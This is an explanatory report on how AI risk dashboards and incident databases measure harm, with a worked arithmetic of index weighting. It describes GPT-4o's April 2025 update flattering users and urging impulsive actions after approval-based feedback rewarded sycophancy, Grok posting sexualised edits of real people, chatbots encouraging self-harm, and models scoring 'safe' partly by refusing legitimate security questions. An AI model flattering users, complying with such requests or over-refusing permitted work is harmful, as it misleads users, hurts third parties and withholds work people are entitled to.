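Dashboard operators can use benchmark scores instead of prose reports, but developers publish few scores for many everyday harms. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, checks which results developers reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. The second group includes tests of fairness, security, truthfulness and human autonomy. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 possible responsible-AI results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5.

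Some of these nine benchmarks test dangerous capabilities rather than everyday harm. Cybench tests hacking skill, and WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, is the only one the chapter describes as measuring fairness. It supplied 30% of the questions in Bench-2-CoP, which drew on benchmarks that developers often cite. Yet at most two of the seven models in Stanford's comparison have a BBQ result. Bias would therefore appear well covered in an audit of benchmarks, but a dashboard that relied on developers' published scores would have almost no recent bias results to display.

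A developer may have tested for a harm even when the dashboard entry is empty. Stanford HAI points out that companies run internal evaluations and adversarial tests but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. Fairness is also hard to score because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a system that helps diagnose patients. That is a good reason not to give every model a single fairness grade, but a weaker reason to withhold results on whether users can get past a model's safeguards, since those results mean much the same thing in most settings.

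Independent evaluators have not filled this gap. According to the chapter, the best-known public platforms, including Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's benchmarking hub, mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. Stanford HAI concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. A dashboard operator who wanted to show a trend in any of these would have to start collecting the data, and a useful history would take years to build.

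### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can run many tests and still have none for a problem its users encounter. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

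OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch. Its automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Expert staff also talked to the model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier, it looked for severe dangers such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old version.

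None of the tests that OpenAI ran before deployment specifically measured sycophancy. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, because the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

The A/B test was misleading because it relied on users' approval, such as how often they gave an answer a thumbs-up, and people often approve of being flattered. A more sycophantic model could therefore get a better result. OpenAI had also begun using the same kind of feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as an additional signal in training. OpenAI thinks this weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

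Approval ratings also come too soon to capture slow harms. Someone might be pleased with every answer for a month and be worse off at the end of it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Small trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, and the company tried it on 5,000 people. The chance that the trial would include nobody who was harmed is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the company then released the update to 500 million people, it would harm about 50,000 of them. Targeted tests can help because evaluators can write prompts from simulated users who are especially vulnerable, instead of waiting for such people to turn up in a trial.

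OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if it could measure them only roughly. Its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included a sycophancy evaluation, and in October the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. At the beginning of the year, OpenAI had not thought these propensities important enough to test before launch. No new skill in the models was needed to make them matter. OpenAI says people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

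Researchers elsewhere have produced tests that a public dashboard could use. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts about companionship. It classifies replies by whether they encourage attachment, for instance by pretending to be human, or maintain boundaries, for instance by suggesting that the user talk to other people. Replies that encouraged attachment were more common across the four models tested. INTIMA is still a proxy, because a high score would not show that anyone had become dependent on a chatbot. But it would have measured something closer to the problem of April 2025 than anything in OpenAI's launch process did.

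Evidence from real users is harder to turn into a score. The chapter also summarises a study by Zhang and colleagues of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, a companion app. They identified six types of harm, including verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. People who post excerpts online are not a random sample, so the study can show that these harms occur but not how often. According to the chapter, most safety frameworks don't cover harms that arise in an ongoing relationship with a chatbot.

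The risk category under which a company lists such a test matters too. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, also tests for sycophancy, but as a possible contributor to loss of control. A company with that concern might test whether a model would mislead the people supervising it without ever examining what happens to a lonely user who talks to it every night.

### Sexualised images from Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexualised poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Image editing was already a common AI capability, and the people harmed most were often not Grok users.

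xAI (2025) had updated its risk framework on 30 December. The document deals with two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use it names four benchmarks, which cover virology, hazardous knowledge, errors in laboratory protocols, and hacking. Under loss of control it names tests of honesty and sycophancy. It sets numerical limits for two things: Grok must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. None of these would register a change in Grok's willingness to make sexual images of real people. An earlier version of the framework, which xAI (2025) published in August, had the same two categories.

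xAI had policies that might have applied. It trained its public models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. It also said that it monitored Grok's public conversations on X and responded rapidly to risks. The company was therefore in a good position to notice the images, many of which appeared on its own network. But nobody outside the company could have used the framework to learn how often Grok complied with such requests, or whether the rate had risen after an update.

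Applying xAI's existing limit to images would not have been enough either. Answering almost one in 20 restricted biology questions, as the limit allows, may be tolerable if few people ask them and most of those who do can't act on the answer. But if users made a million requests for images undressing someone, the same limit would permit almost 50,000 images, each of which could harm the person in it as soon as it was posted. For a harm this common, an operator would need to show the number of images as well as the refusal rate.

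xAI's framework quotes its definition of catastrophe from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The definition sets nearly the same single-incident threshold as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It also requires the model to have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Harm from images requested by thousands of separate users would not fit this definition, however many people were hurt, because the harm is spread over many incidents and a human asked for each image.

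The first legal responses came instead from authorities that oversee online platforms and protect consumers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later, and the European Commission began investigating X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. These investigations partly support the industry's argument that other laws cover what frontier frameworks leave out, but they began only after the images had spread.

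xAI (2026) published a new framework that took effect on 30 June. Its four domains are the EU Code's four mandatory risks. It also says that harms may affect fundamental rights, and that xAI may assess other risks where they are relevant to a particular model. This could provide a basis for including sexual imagery, but none of the four domains is about it, and the framework sets out no indicator for it.

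xAI's June framework is in places less informative about measurement than the December version, although a comparison of headings would show that its coverage had doubled. The December version named its benchmarks for biological and cyber risks, whereas the June version says, for CBRN, that xAI "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" without naming them. The June version also has separate sections on how the company addresses CBRN, loss of control and cyber offence, but none on how it addresses manipulation.

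An indicator for this harm would not be especially difficult to build. Evaluators could ask each new model to undress adults in photographs made for the purpose with the subjects' consent, vary the wording, and publish the share of requests it refuses. Testing for sexual images of children is harder because making one is a crime in many countries, even to test a safeguard. Evaluators would need legal authorisation or would have to stop short of producing an image. They would also need to repeat the tests whenever the company changed the product, because a restriction in the app, rather than in the model, may be blocking the images.

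Reuel and colleagues had given xAI a score of 0 on all seven of their dimensions, based on release reports for three models. One of the seven was sensitive content, which includes offensive imagery. This was public evidence, some months before the images appeared, that xAI was publishing nothing outsiders could use to judge this kind of risk. The scores do not amount to a prediction, since several other developers also scored 0 on every dimension and had no comparable scandal.

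### Job losses and concentration of power

It is harder to decide whether a dashboard should have included job losses or concentration of power. Neither is a property of a particular model, and other institutions already collect relevant statistics. Stanford HAI's AI Index covers responsible AI and the economy in separate chapters.

AI dashboards have good reason to leave job losses to economists. Government statisticians have surveyed large samples of households and employers for decades, and they know how to adjust for seasons and recessions. Dashboard staff would probably do this worse. They would also struggle to estimate how many job losses each model caused, because a company that cuts jobs may be using several models or may be cutting them for unrelated reasons. And if an operator averaged an unemployment figure with a score for cyber offence, the result would have no clear meaning.

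Reuel and colleagues argue that excluding social impacts from evaluation frameworks "underestimates the risks of deployment". Whether this is true of a particular dashboard depends mainly on what its operator claims it shows. An overall grade for "AI risk" that omits job losses will give too favourable a picture if those losses are growing, but a dashboard called "cyber risk" does not understate them by leaving them out, because nobody would look for them there.

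Official statistics may also be too coarse to fill the gap. SSRC MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a summary of the whole Index, reports that AI's disruption of work "has moved from prediction to reality" and is hitting young workers first. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, and a tenth of them lose their jobs. Total employment would fall by 0.2%, which could easily be lost in ordinary fluctuations in employment. To detect the drop, statisticians would have to break the figures down by age and occupation, then compare these workers with similar workers whose jobs are less exposed to AI. Economists produce such comparisons, but readers of an AI dashboard won't see them unless the operator links to them.

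Dashboards should probably show employment data beside the risk grades but leave it out of their calculation. An operator could republish an employment series from a statistical agency or research group for the occupations most exposed to AI, with its date and a warning that AI is only one possible cause of any change. This would take little work and preserve the economists' methods. It would also show readers that the grades exclude employment, so they would not mistake a low cyber grade for good news about AI in general while employment among young programmers was falling. An operator who doesn't want to republish the data can state that the dashboard excludes employment and name the organisation that measures it.

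That solution works less well for concentration of power, which has no standard measure like the unemployment rate. Some relevant facts are economic, and Reuel and colleagues include financial cost among their dimensions partly because high computing costs keep smaller organisations out and leave a few with most of the access. But a developer's spending is only an indirect measure of its power, and 54% of release reports omit even that.

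Competition authorities measure market concentration more directly with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. If four companies each had 25% of the market for AI models, the index would be 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one had 70% and the other three had 10% each, it would be 70² + 3 × 10², or 5,200. A dashboard could calculate the index every quarter from revenue or computing capacity if companies disclosed enough to estimate their shares.

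Even a good estimate of market share would miss much of what people fear about concentration of power. A government might use AI to monitor its opponents, or a company's leaders might use it to do work that once required the cooperation of thousands of employees who could have refused. Neither would necessarily change any company's market share. Political scientists measure parts of this, such as press freedom and the independence of courts, but they rate countries and do not isolate the effect of AI. The argument that the subject belongs in other statistics is weakest here, because those statistics mostly do not exist yet. A dashboard operator has little to republish, and the honest course is to list concentration of power as an exclusion and say that no good indicator is available.

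## What incident counts miss

A dashboard operator can still count cases of a harm that no test covers. Two of the best-known incident databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, have grown quickly. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

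*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's monitor had about six times as many incidents, although both cover the whole world and rely mainly on the news. Much of that gap probably comes from how each one finds events and separates one event from the next.

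### How an event becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues compare the process of recording an AI incident to a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and report it, and then the people who run the database have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. A job applicant rejected by hiring software may never notice the harm, because she can't know that a human recruiter would have interviewed her.

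Losses compound across the steps between an incident and its entry in a database. Suppose, hypothetically, that a striking incident such as a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each of five steps, and a slow, private harm has a 50% chance. The database would record 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the crashes and 0.5⁵, or 3%, of the private harms. If the two were equally common, crashes would appear about 19 times as often.

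The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out that database's current rules, which date from 1 October. The OECD describes its own rules in the methodology for its monitor.

| Step | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Depends on others | Depends on others | Slow or thinly spread harm; harm to people who don't know that software judged them |
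| Attributing it to AI | A source must show that the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without AI | The news service must have tagged the event with an AI concept | Decisions by software that nobody mentions |
| Reporting it | Mostly news, with some court filings, academic articles and social media posts | News articles only | Harm inside private organisations or in countries with little press freedom |
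| Finding the report | Contributors submit what they have read | Software searches every day | Local stories and, above all in the first database, stories in languages other than English |
| Classifying it | Human editors apply a five-question test | Language models sort events and articles | Patterns with no identifiable event; cases that a model misreads |

The editors ask five questions: was there a specific event, is an AI system identifiable, did it help to cause the event, was there harm or a credible near miss, and is the evidence adequate? Requiring a specific event keeps some of the best evidence of discrimination out of the count. If a study shows that a bank's software turns down one ethnic group more often than another, the database files it as an "issue" until someone identifies particular decisions. Yet discrimination is often visible only in statistics, since a single refused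 applicant can't show how the bank would have treated somebody else.

A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the editors include the event. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually don't. The rule sensibly excludes trivial malfunctions, but it means nobody can use the database to learn how often built-in safeguards work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, has a similar gap because organisations seldom report the controls that worked.

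The database also relies on a small group for most of its reports. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in incidents they happen to read about, although some run searches or use translation software. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. News stories are also limited evidence of what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes the criticism that a database built on them is of limited use for learning about failures in how organisations put AI into practice.

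The OECD's software searches more widely, but it can count one event as several. It collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. If a family sues a year after a death, the lawsuit may be counted as a second incident, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors would add it to the first.

Entries also vary widely in how many instances of harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Those 12 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries. A chart that counts entries would give each of those two the same weight as an entry about one person's death.

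### How late a count can be

Some incidents become public months after they happen. In Australia, an incident involving access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, took place in June 2026 but became public only in September. A dashboard that published its June figures in July could not have included it, whatever its inclusion rules.

If both databases add the case, they may well list it under different months. The AI Incident Database uses the date of the event where it can, so the case would count toward its June figure. The OECD's entries are dated by the news report, so there it would count toward September.

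Recent counts are provisional. Our World in Data republishes figures from the AI Incident Database in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, and warns that numbers for past years continue to change. Many reports never establish when the harm began. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases, including the AIAAIC Repository, into 9,001 incidents since 2016. They studied 1,901 of these closely and found a starting date for 1,036. For the other 865, they had to use the date in the database.

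### The denominator problem

Even a complete and prompt count would leave out how much people use AI. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes this as the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may have become better at detecting or reporting failures, or use may have doubled.

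Suppose a database records 100 incidents in a year when people use a system a billion times, and 200 the next year, when they use it three billion times. The count doubles, but each use becomes safer, because the rate falls by a third, from 100 incidents per billion uses to about 67. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would care mostly about the rate, while a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire would need the count.

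This example assumes that the database catches the same share of incidents in both years. If it caught 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, because journalists took more interest, the true number stayed at 1,000 and the rate fell by two thirds. If the share instead fell from 10% to 5%, the true number rose from 1,000 to 4,000 and the rate rose by a third. Knowing the amount of use does not help much if the share of incidents the database catches is changing.

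Automated road vehicles largely avoid both difficulties. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and records of miles driven provide the denominator, so Santoro points to crashes per million miles as a rate that regulators can compare between companies and over time. Waymo, a robotaxi company, announced 100 million fully autonomous miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, in posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. If its total number of crashes had also doubled between those dates, its average crash rate would not have changed. Miles are an imperfect unit, since a mile of motorway is easier to drive than a mile of city streets, but they are good enough to reveal large changes. The AI Incident Database contrasts its own field with aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

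Most other uses of AI have no agreed unit for counting them. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but no public body counts how many hiring decisions AI shapes. In health care, Santoro considers three possible denominators: every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which AI is active.

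The choice of denominator can greatly change the rate of harm. Suppose ten patients come to harm in 1,000 encounters, which involve 2,000 AI-assisted decisions and 100,000 outputs. The rate is 1% per encounter, 0.5% per decision and 0.01% per output. If the hospital installed a tool that added 100,000 background alerts, the rate per output would halve without any patient being safer. Decisions seem the best of the three denominators for most purposes because they tie the count to moments when AI could affect care, but Santoro says most electronic health records don't yet flag them.

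### Sorting harms by trajectory

The AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact are working on a partial solution. Santoro, who advises the project, says it aims to sort types of incident into phases, from rare to rapidly expanding to endemic. Mengesha and colleagues' published framework instead uses four trajectories, based on changes in harm and in exposure (the number of opportunities for harm).

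An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period, and then estimates exposure and harm in two periods. A type of harm is *escalating* if harm per exposure is rising and exposure is steady or rising. It is *mitigating* if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is steady or falling, *concentrating* if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is steady or rising, and *receding* if harm per exposure is falling and exposure is steady or falling. If the evidence is too weak to tell, it is *unclassifiable*.

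The team's main example is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times as many |
| Distinct individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
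| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

A dashboard that displayed matching OECD entries would have shown an almost tenfold rise. The team found only three distinct cases among the 77 entries, most of which were duplicates or general articles about the problem. The team's estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose far less, and the estimated share of conversations that were harmful fell. The team classified the harm as mitigating, although it estimated that there were about 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

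These estimates are rough. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the team applied that figure to every chatbot. The team also used OpenAI's results on how often OpenAI's models gave undesired answers. Those results came from conversations that OpenAI considered challenging, so they probably overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. But companion apps popular with teenagers may behave worse than ChatGPT. When the team simulated the uncertainty, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

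The team could not classify cyber-attacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts mostly go unreported. The method also compares only two periods, so it would miss a sharp rise that reversed between them. It still clearly improves on a chart of raw counts, because an analyst has to state what is missing before claiming a trend.

### Estimating unrecorded incidents

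An analyst with two databases can try to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals.

Let the first database hold *n*₁ incidents, the second *n*₂, and let *m* appear in both. The second database has then caught a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first one's incidents. If it is equally likely to catch an incident whether or not the first database has it, it has also caught about *m*/*n*₁ of all *N* incidents. So *n*₂ = *N* × *m*/*n*₁, which gives:

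*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In an invented example, one database holds 400 incidents, a second holds 800, and 200 appear in both. The estimated total is 400 × 800 / 200, or 1,600. Together the databases hold 1,000 distinct incidents, so about 600 would be missing from both.

The calculation underestimates the total if both databases take their incidents from the same newspapers. Suppose 4,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 1,600 of them. If the first database independently picked up a quarter of the covered incidents and the second picked up half, they would hold 400 and 800, with 200 in common. The formula would again give 1,600, which is the number of incidents in the newspapers. The other 2,400 could not have entered either database, so the overlap can't be used to estimate them.

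If both databases were more likely to include incidents with the most coverage, the overlap might be 320 instead of 200, and the estimate would be even lower, at 1,000. A large overlap can therefore look like evidence that the databases contain nearly every incident, even when they only contain the same prominent ones.

Errors in matching can push the estimate the other way. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged their databases, they told a language model to keep records apart if it was unsure whether they described the same incident, reasoning that a wrong match erases an incident while a missed match leaves a duplicate. That rule works well for building a list but would work poorly for estimating a total. If an analyst recognised only 160 of the 200 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,600 to 2,000.

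More sources would help if at least some of them don't depend on the news. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a related method to deaths at sea. For each known incident, the researchers record which of several reporting systems included it and how many people died. They divide the incidents into groups and estimate the unseen incidents and deaths separately for each. A similar study of AI could combine news databases with insurance claims, court records and complaints to regulators. It would still miss harms that nobody recognised, since none of these sources would include them.

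### What mandatory reporting can add

Laws that require companies to report incidents could provide data that doesn't depend on news coverage. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to report them to the EU AI Office. Santoro expected the Act's incident reporting to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Much of the reporting he expected will therefore probably come later.

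California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to only a handful of developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and takes effect in January 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

These duties should be most useful for events inside AI companies, which outsiders would otherwise learn about only if the companies chose to disclose them. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could plausibly fall under security or loss of control. The sycophantic chatbot and the sexualised images described earlier fit the California law much less well. Mengesha and colleagues say the EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

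The larger limitation is that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, and a dashboard operator can't use reports that stay in a regulator's files. Confidentiality is reasonable, since a company may be more candid if its account won't appear in a newspaper. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for reports other than a public count, such as preventing repeat failures, identifying new risks and checking whether safeguards work. One detailed account of a failure may be enough to prevent a repeat.

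US securities law requires listed companies to publicly disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the filings never mentioned the relevant type of risk. They covered it for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and concentration of power.

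The companies reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents. In December 2018, for instance, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI. Such an omission can be legal, because an accident that is serious for the people hurt may still be too small to matter to investors. Filings also leave out companies with no duty to file. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the US securities regulator, and OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

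Regulators could make the new duties much more useful to the public without releasing individual reports. They could publish quarterly totals for each type of harm, along with the number of companies covered and the amount of use where companies can measure it. They might need to group small totals so that readers could not identify a company. A dashboard operator would then have an incident count that did not depend on press interest and, for some systems at least, a measure of use to divide it by.

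## How coverage changes an index score

A dashboard operator who obtains a new incident count or test result has to decide whether to show it separately or combine it with other indicators in an index. Combining it can raise or lower the index, turn a falling trend into a rising one, or move one company ahead of another, even when every number in the calculation is correct.

### The arithmetic of an added indicator

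In this invented example, an index averages the scores of three risk domains, and higher scores mean more danger. All three domains scored 40 last year. They now score 36, 38 and 40, so the index has fallen from 40 to 38. Over the same year, a fourth domain, which the operator had left out of the index, rose from 40 to 62.

| What the operator reports | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of three domains | 40 | 38 |
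| Highest of three domains | 40 | 40 |
| Mean of four domains | 40 | 44 |
| Highest of four domains | 40 | 62 |

Depending on the row, the operator could truthfully report that risk had fallen, held steady, risen a little or risen sharply.

It is easy to work out how far the new indicator has to rise to reverse the trend. Let *w* be its weight, meaning its share of the index, so that the old indicators together keep 1 − *w*. If the old index fell by *d* and the new indicator rose by *r*, the enlarged index changes by:

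*w* × *r* − (1 − *w*) × *d*

This is positive, so the index rises, when:

*r* > *d* × (1 − *w*) / *w*

In the example, *w* is 1/4 and *d* is 2, so the threshold is 2 × 0.75 / 0.25, or 6 points. If the fourth domain had risen by 6 points, to 46, the mean would have stayed at 40. It rose by 22 points, so the mean increased.

When all the indicators have equal weight and the index already has *n* of them, the threshold is *n* times *d*. A single indicator therefore has little effect on a long index. If one of 40 indicators went from 0 to 100, the mean would rise by only 2.5 points, and an average fall of 2.6 points in the other 39 would cancel that rise. An index that takes the highest score has the opposite weakness, because one bad reading determines the result regardless of the other indicators.

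An operator who looked at the results before deciding what to include could choose which trend the index shows. Publishing the inclusion criteria beforehand would prevent this, but the index would still omit any domain nobody had thought of.

### Weights and rankings on the EuroSafeAI index

The same rule works for rankings if *d* is one company's lead on the existing indicators and *r* is its rival's lead on the new one. EuroSafeAI publishes enough detail about its Systemic Risk Index for anyone to try this on real scores. The index draws on 19 benchmarks, and a higher score means a safer model. (The expanded dashboard lists 20 benchmarks, perhaps because some of its human-rights tests share a source.)

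The published figures match a simple average of the benchmarks within each domain, followed by a simple average of the four domains. A benchmark's weight therefore depends on how many others the team selected for its domain. The only loss-of-control test makes up 25% of the overall score, while each of the 11 manipulation benchmarks makes up about 2.3%. The team need not have judged the loss-of-control test 11 times as important as a manipulation benchmark to give it 11 times the weight. A company that trails its rival by one point on every other benchmark could overtake it with a lead of just over three points on the loss-of-control test, but would need a lead of more than 43 points on a single manipulation benchmark.

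Three of the benchmarks displayed are "diagnostic" and do not count towards any grade. Two of them appear under cyber offence. One is the test of resistance to hijacking, and the other is a set of legitimate security questions on which a model loses points for refusing to answer. The table shows how five companies' cyber scores would change if the team counted these tests.

| Company | Published score, three benchmarks | With the hijacking test | With the legitimate questions | With both |
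|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.3 | 79.8 | 68.6 | 74.8 |
| xAI | 71.2 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Meta | 34.3 | 33.6 | 47.9 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek | 23.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 49.0 |
| Mistral | 10.2 | 29.2 | 32.4 | 43.1 |

Anthropic leads xAI by 2.1 points on the three graded benchmarks. If the index also counted the two diagnostics, they would have a combined weight of 2/5. xAI would then overtake Anthropic, because it leads by 4.9 points on the diagnostics and would need a lead of only about 3.2. DeepSeek would also overtake Meta, and Mistral's score would roughly quadruple.

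The team had good reason not to grade the legitimate questions, because they measure usefulness more than safety. Mistral scores 98.8 on them, probably in part because its models will answer almost anything, including requests for help with attacks. It still makes sense to display the result because, as Emmerson and colleagues point out, a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence. Anthropic's models have the best cyber score and the lowest score on the legitimate questions (54.6), so some of their apparent safety may come from refusing too much. The case for leaving out the hijacking test is weaker, since an attacker could use a hijacked agent to break into other systems.

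The third diagnostic is WMDP, the test of weapons knowledge. Correct answers lower a model's score, and all nine companies on the dashboard score below 10. If the team counted this test toward the grades, Anthropic's CBRN score would fall from 85.7 to 59.8, or from an A- to a C+. The nine companies would stay in the same order because they all do about equally badly on the test.

### Average and worst-case scoring

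Visitors to the dashboard can choose between an average and a worst-case view. The average gives half its weight to reworded versions of each request and half to a version set in a simulated workplace. The worst-case view takes a model's lowest score on each item and averages these across items.

How far a model's score drops when it must handle every version of a request safely depends on how its failures are distributed. If it handles each of five versions safely 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it handles all five safely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it always fails on the same tenth of requests, however they are worded, the score stays at 90%. A large drop therefore suggests that somebody who keeps rewording a request will often find a version that gets an unsafe response.

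Switching to the worst case lowered each of the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. The table includes the models with the smallest and largest drops.

| Model | Reworded requests | Simulated workplace | Average | Worst case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

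Gemma and Llama have almost the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is more than 14 points lower. On this evidence, a company choosing between them for a public chatbot should prefer Gemma, because some users will try many wordings.

These two models are also a real example of a ranking that depends on coverage. If the index included only the reworded requests, Gemma would lead by almost six points. Adding the workplace scenarios puts Llama ahead by 0.07 points. That difference is far too small to be meaningful, but a table sorted by average score would still list Llama first.

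A worst-case score tends to fall as testers add versions of a request, because each version gives the model another chance to fail. With ten independent versions instead of five, the score in the earlier example would drop from 59% to 35% with no change in the model's behavior. Readers therefore can't directly compare worst-case scores from dashboards that use different numbers of versions.

Faulty rewordings also distort results more in the worst-case view, because a single low score determines an item's result. The human rater who checked altered items for Emmerson and colleagues judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Among manipulation items that the team had paraphrased or moved to a different register, only half did. Some of the points lost on manipulation may therefore reflect a changed question rather than a less safe model.

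The company grades discussed above appear to come from the worst-case view. Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 is close to its two models' worst-case scores (73.1 and 73.2) and well below their average scores (87.9 and 89.9). But the software takes the worst case only across different versions of an item. It still averages across items, benchmarks and domains, so a good CBRN score can make up for a poor manipulation score. If the dashboard ranked companies by their weakest domain instead, Z.ai would overtake xAI and Alibaba would overtake Google.

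### The capability setting

The dashboard's second control concerns how much a model's general capability should count against it. A very capable model that occasionally agrees to a harmful request may be more dangerous than a weak model that often does. Emmerson and colleagues combine the two considerations in a weighted geometric mean:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score and *c* is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The weight *w* now applies to capability, and the visitor sets it with a slider. The result is the safety score alone at *w* = 0, while at *w* = 1 the safety score has no effect and the least capable model ranks first.

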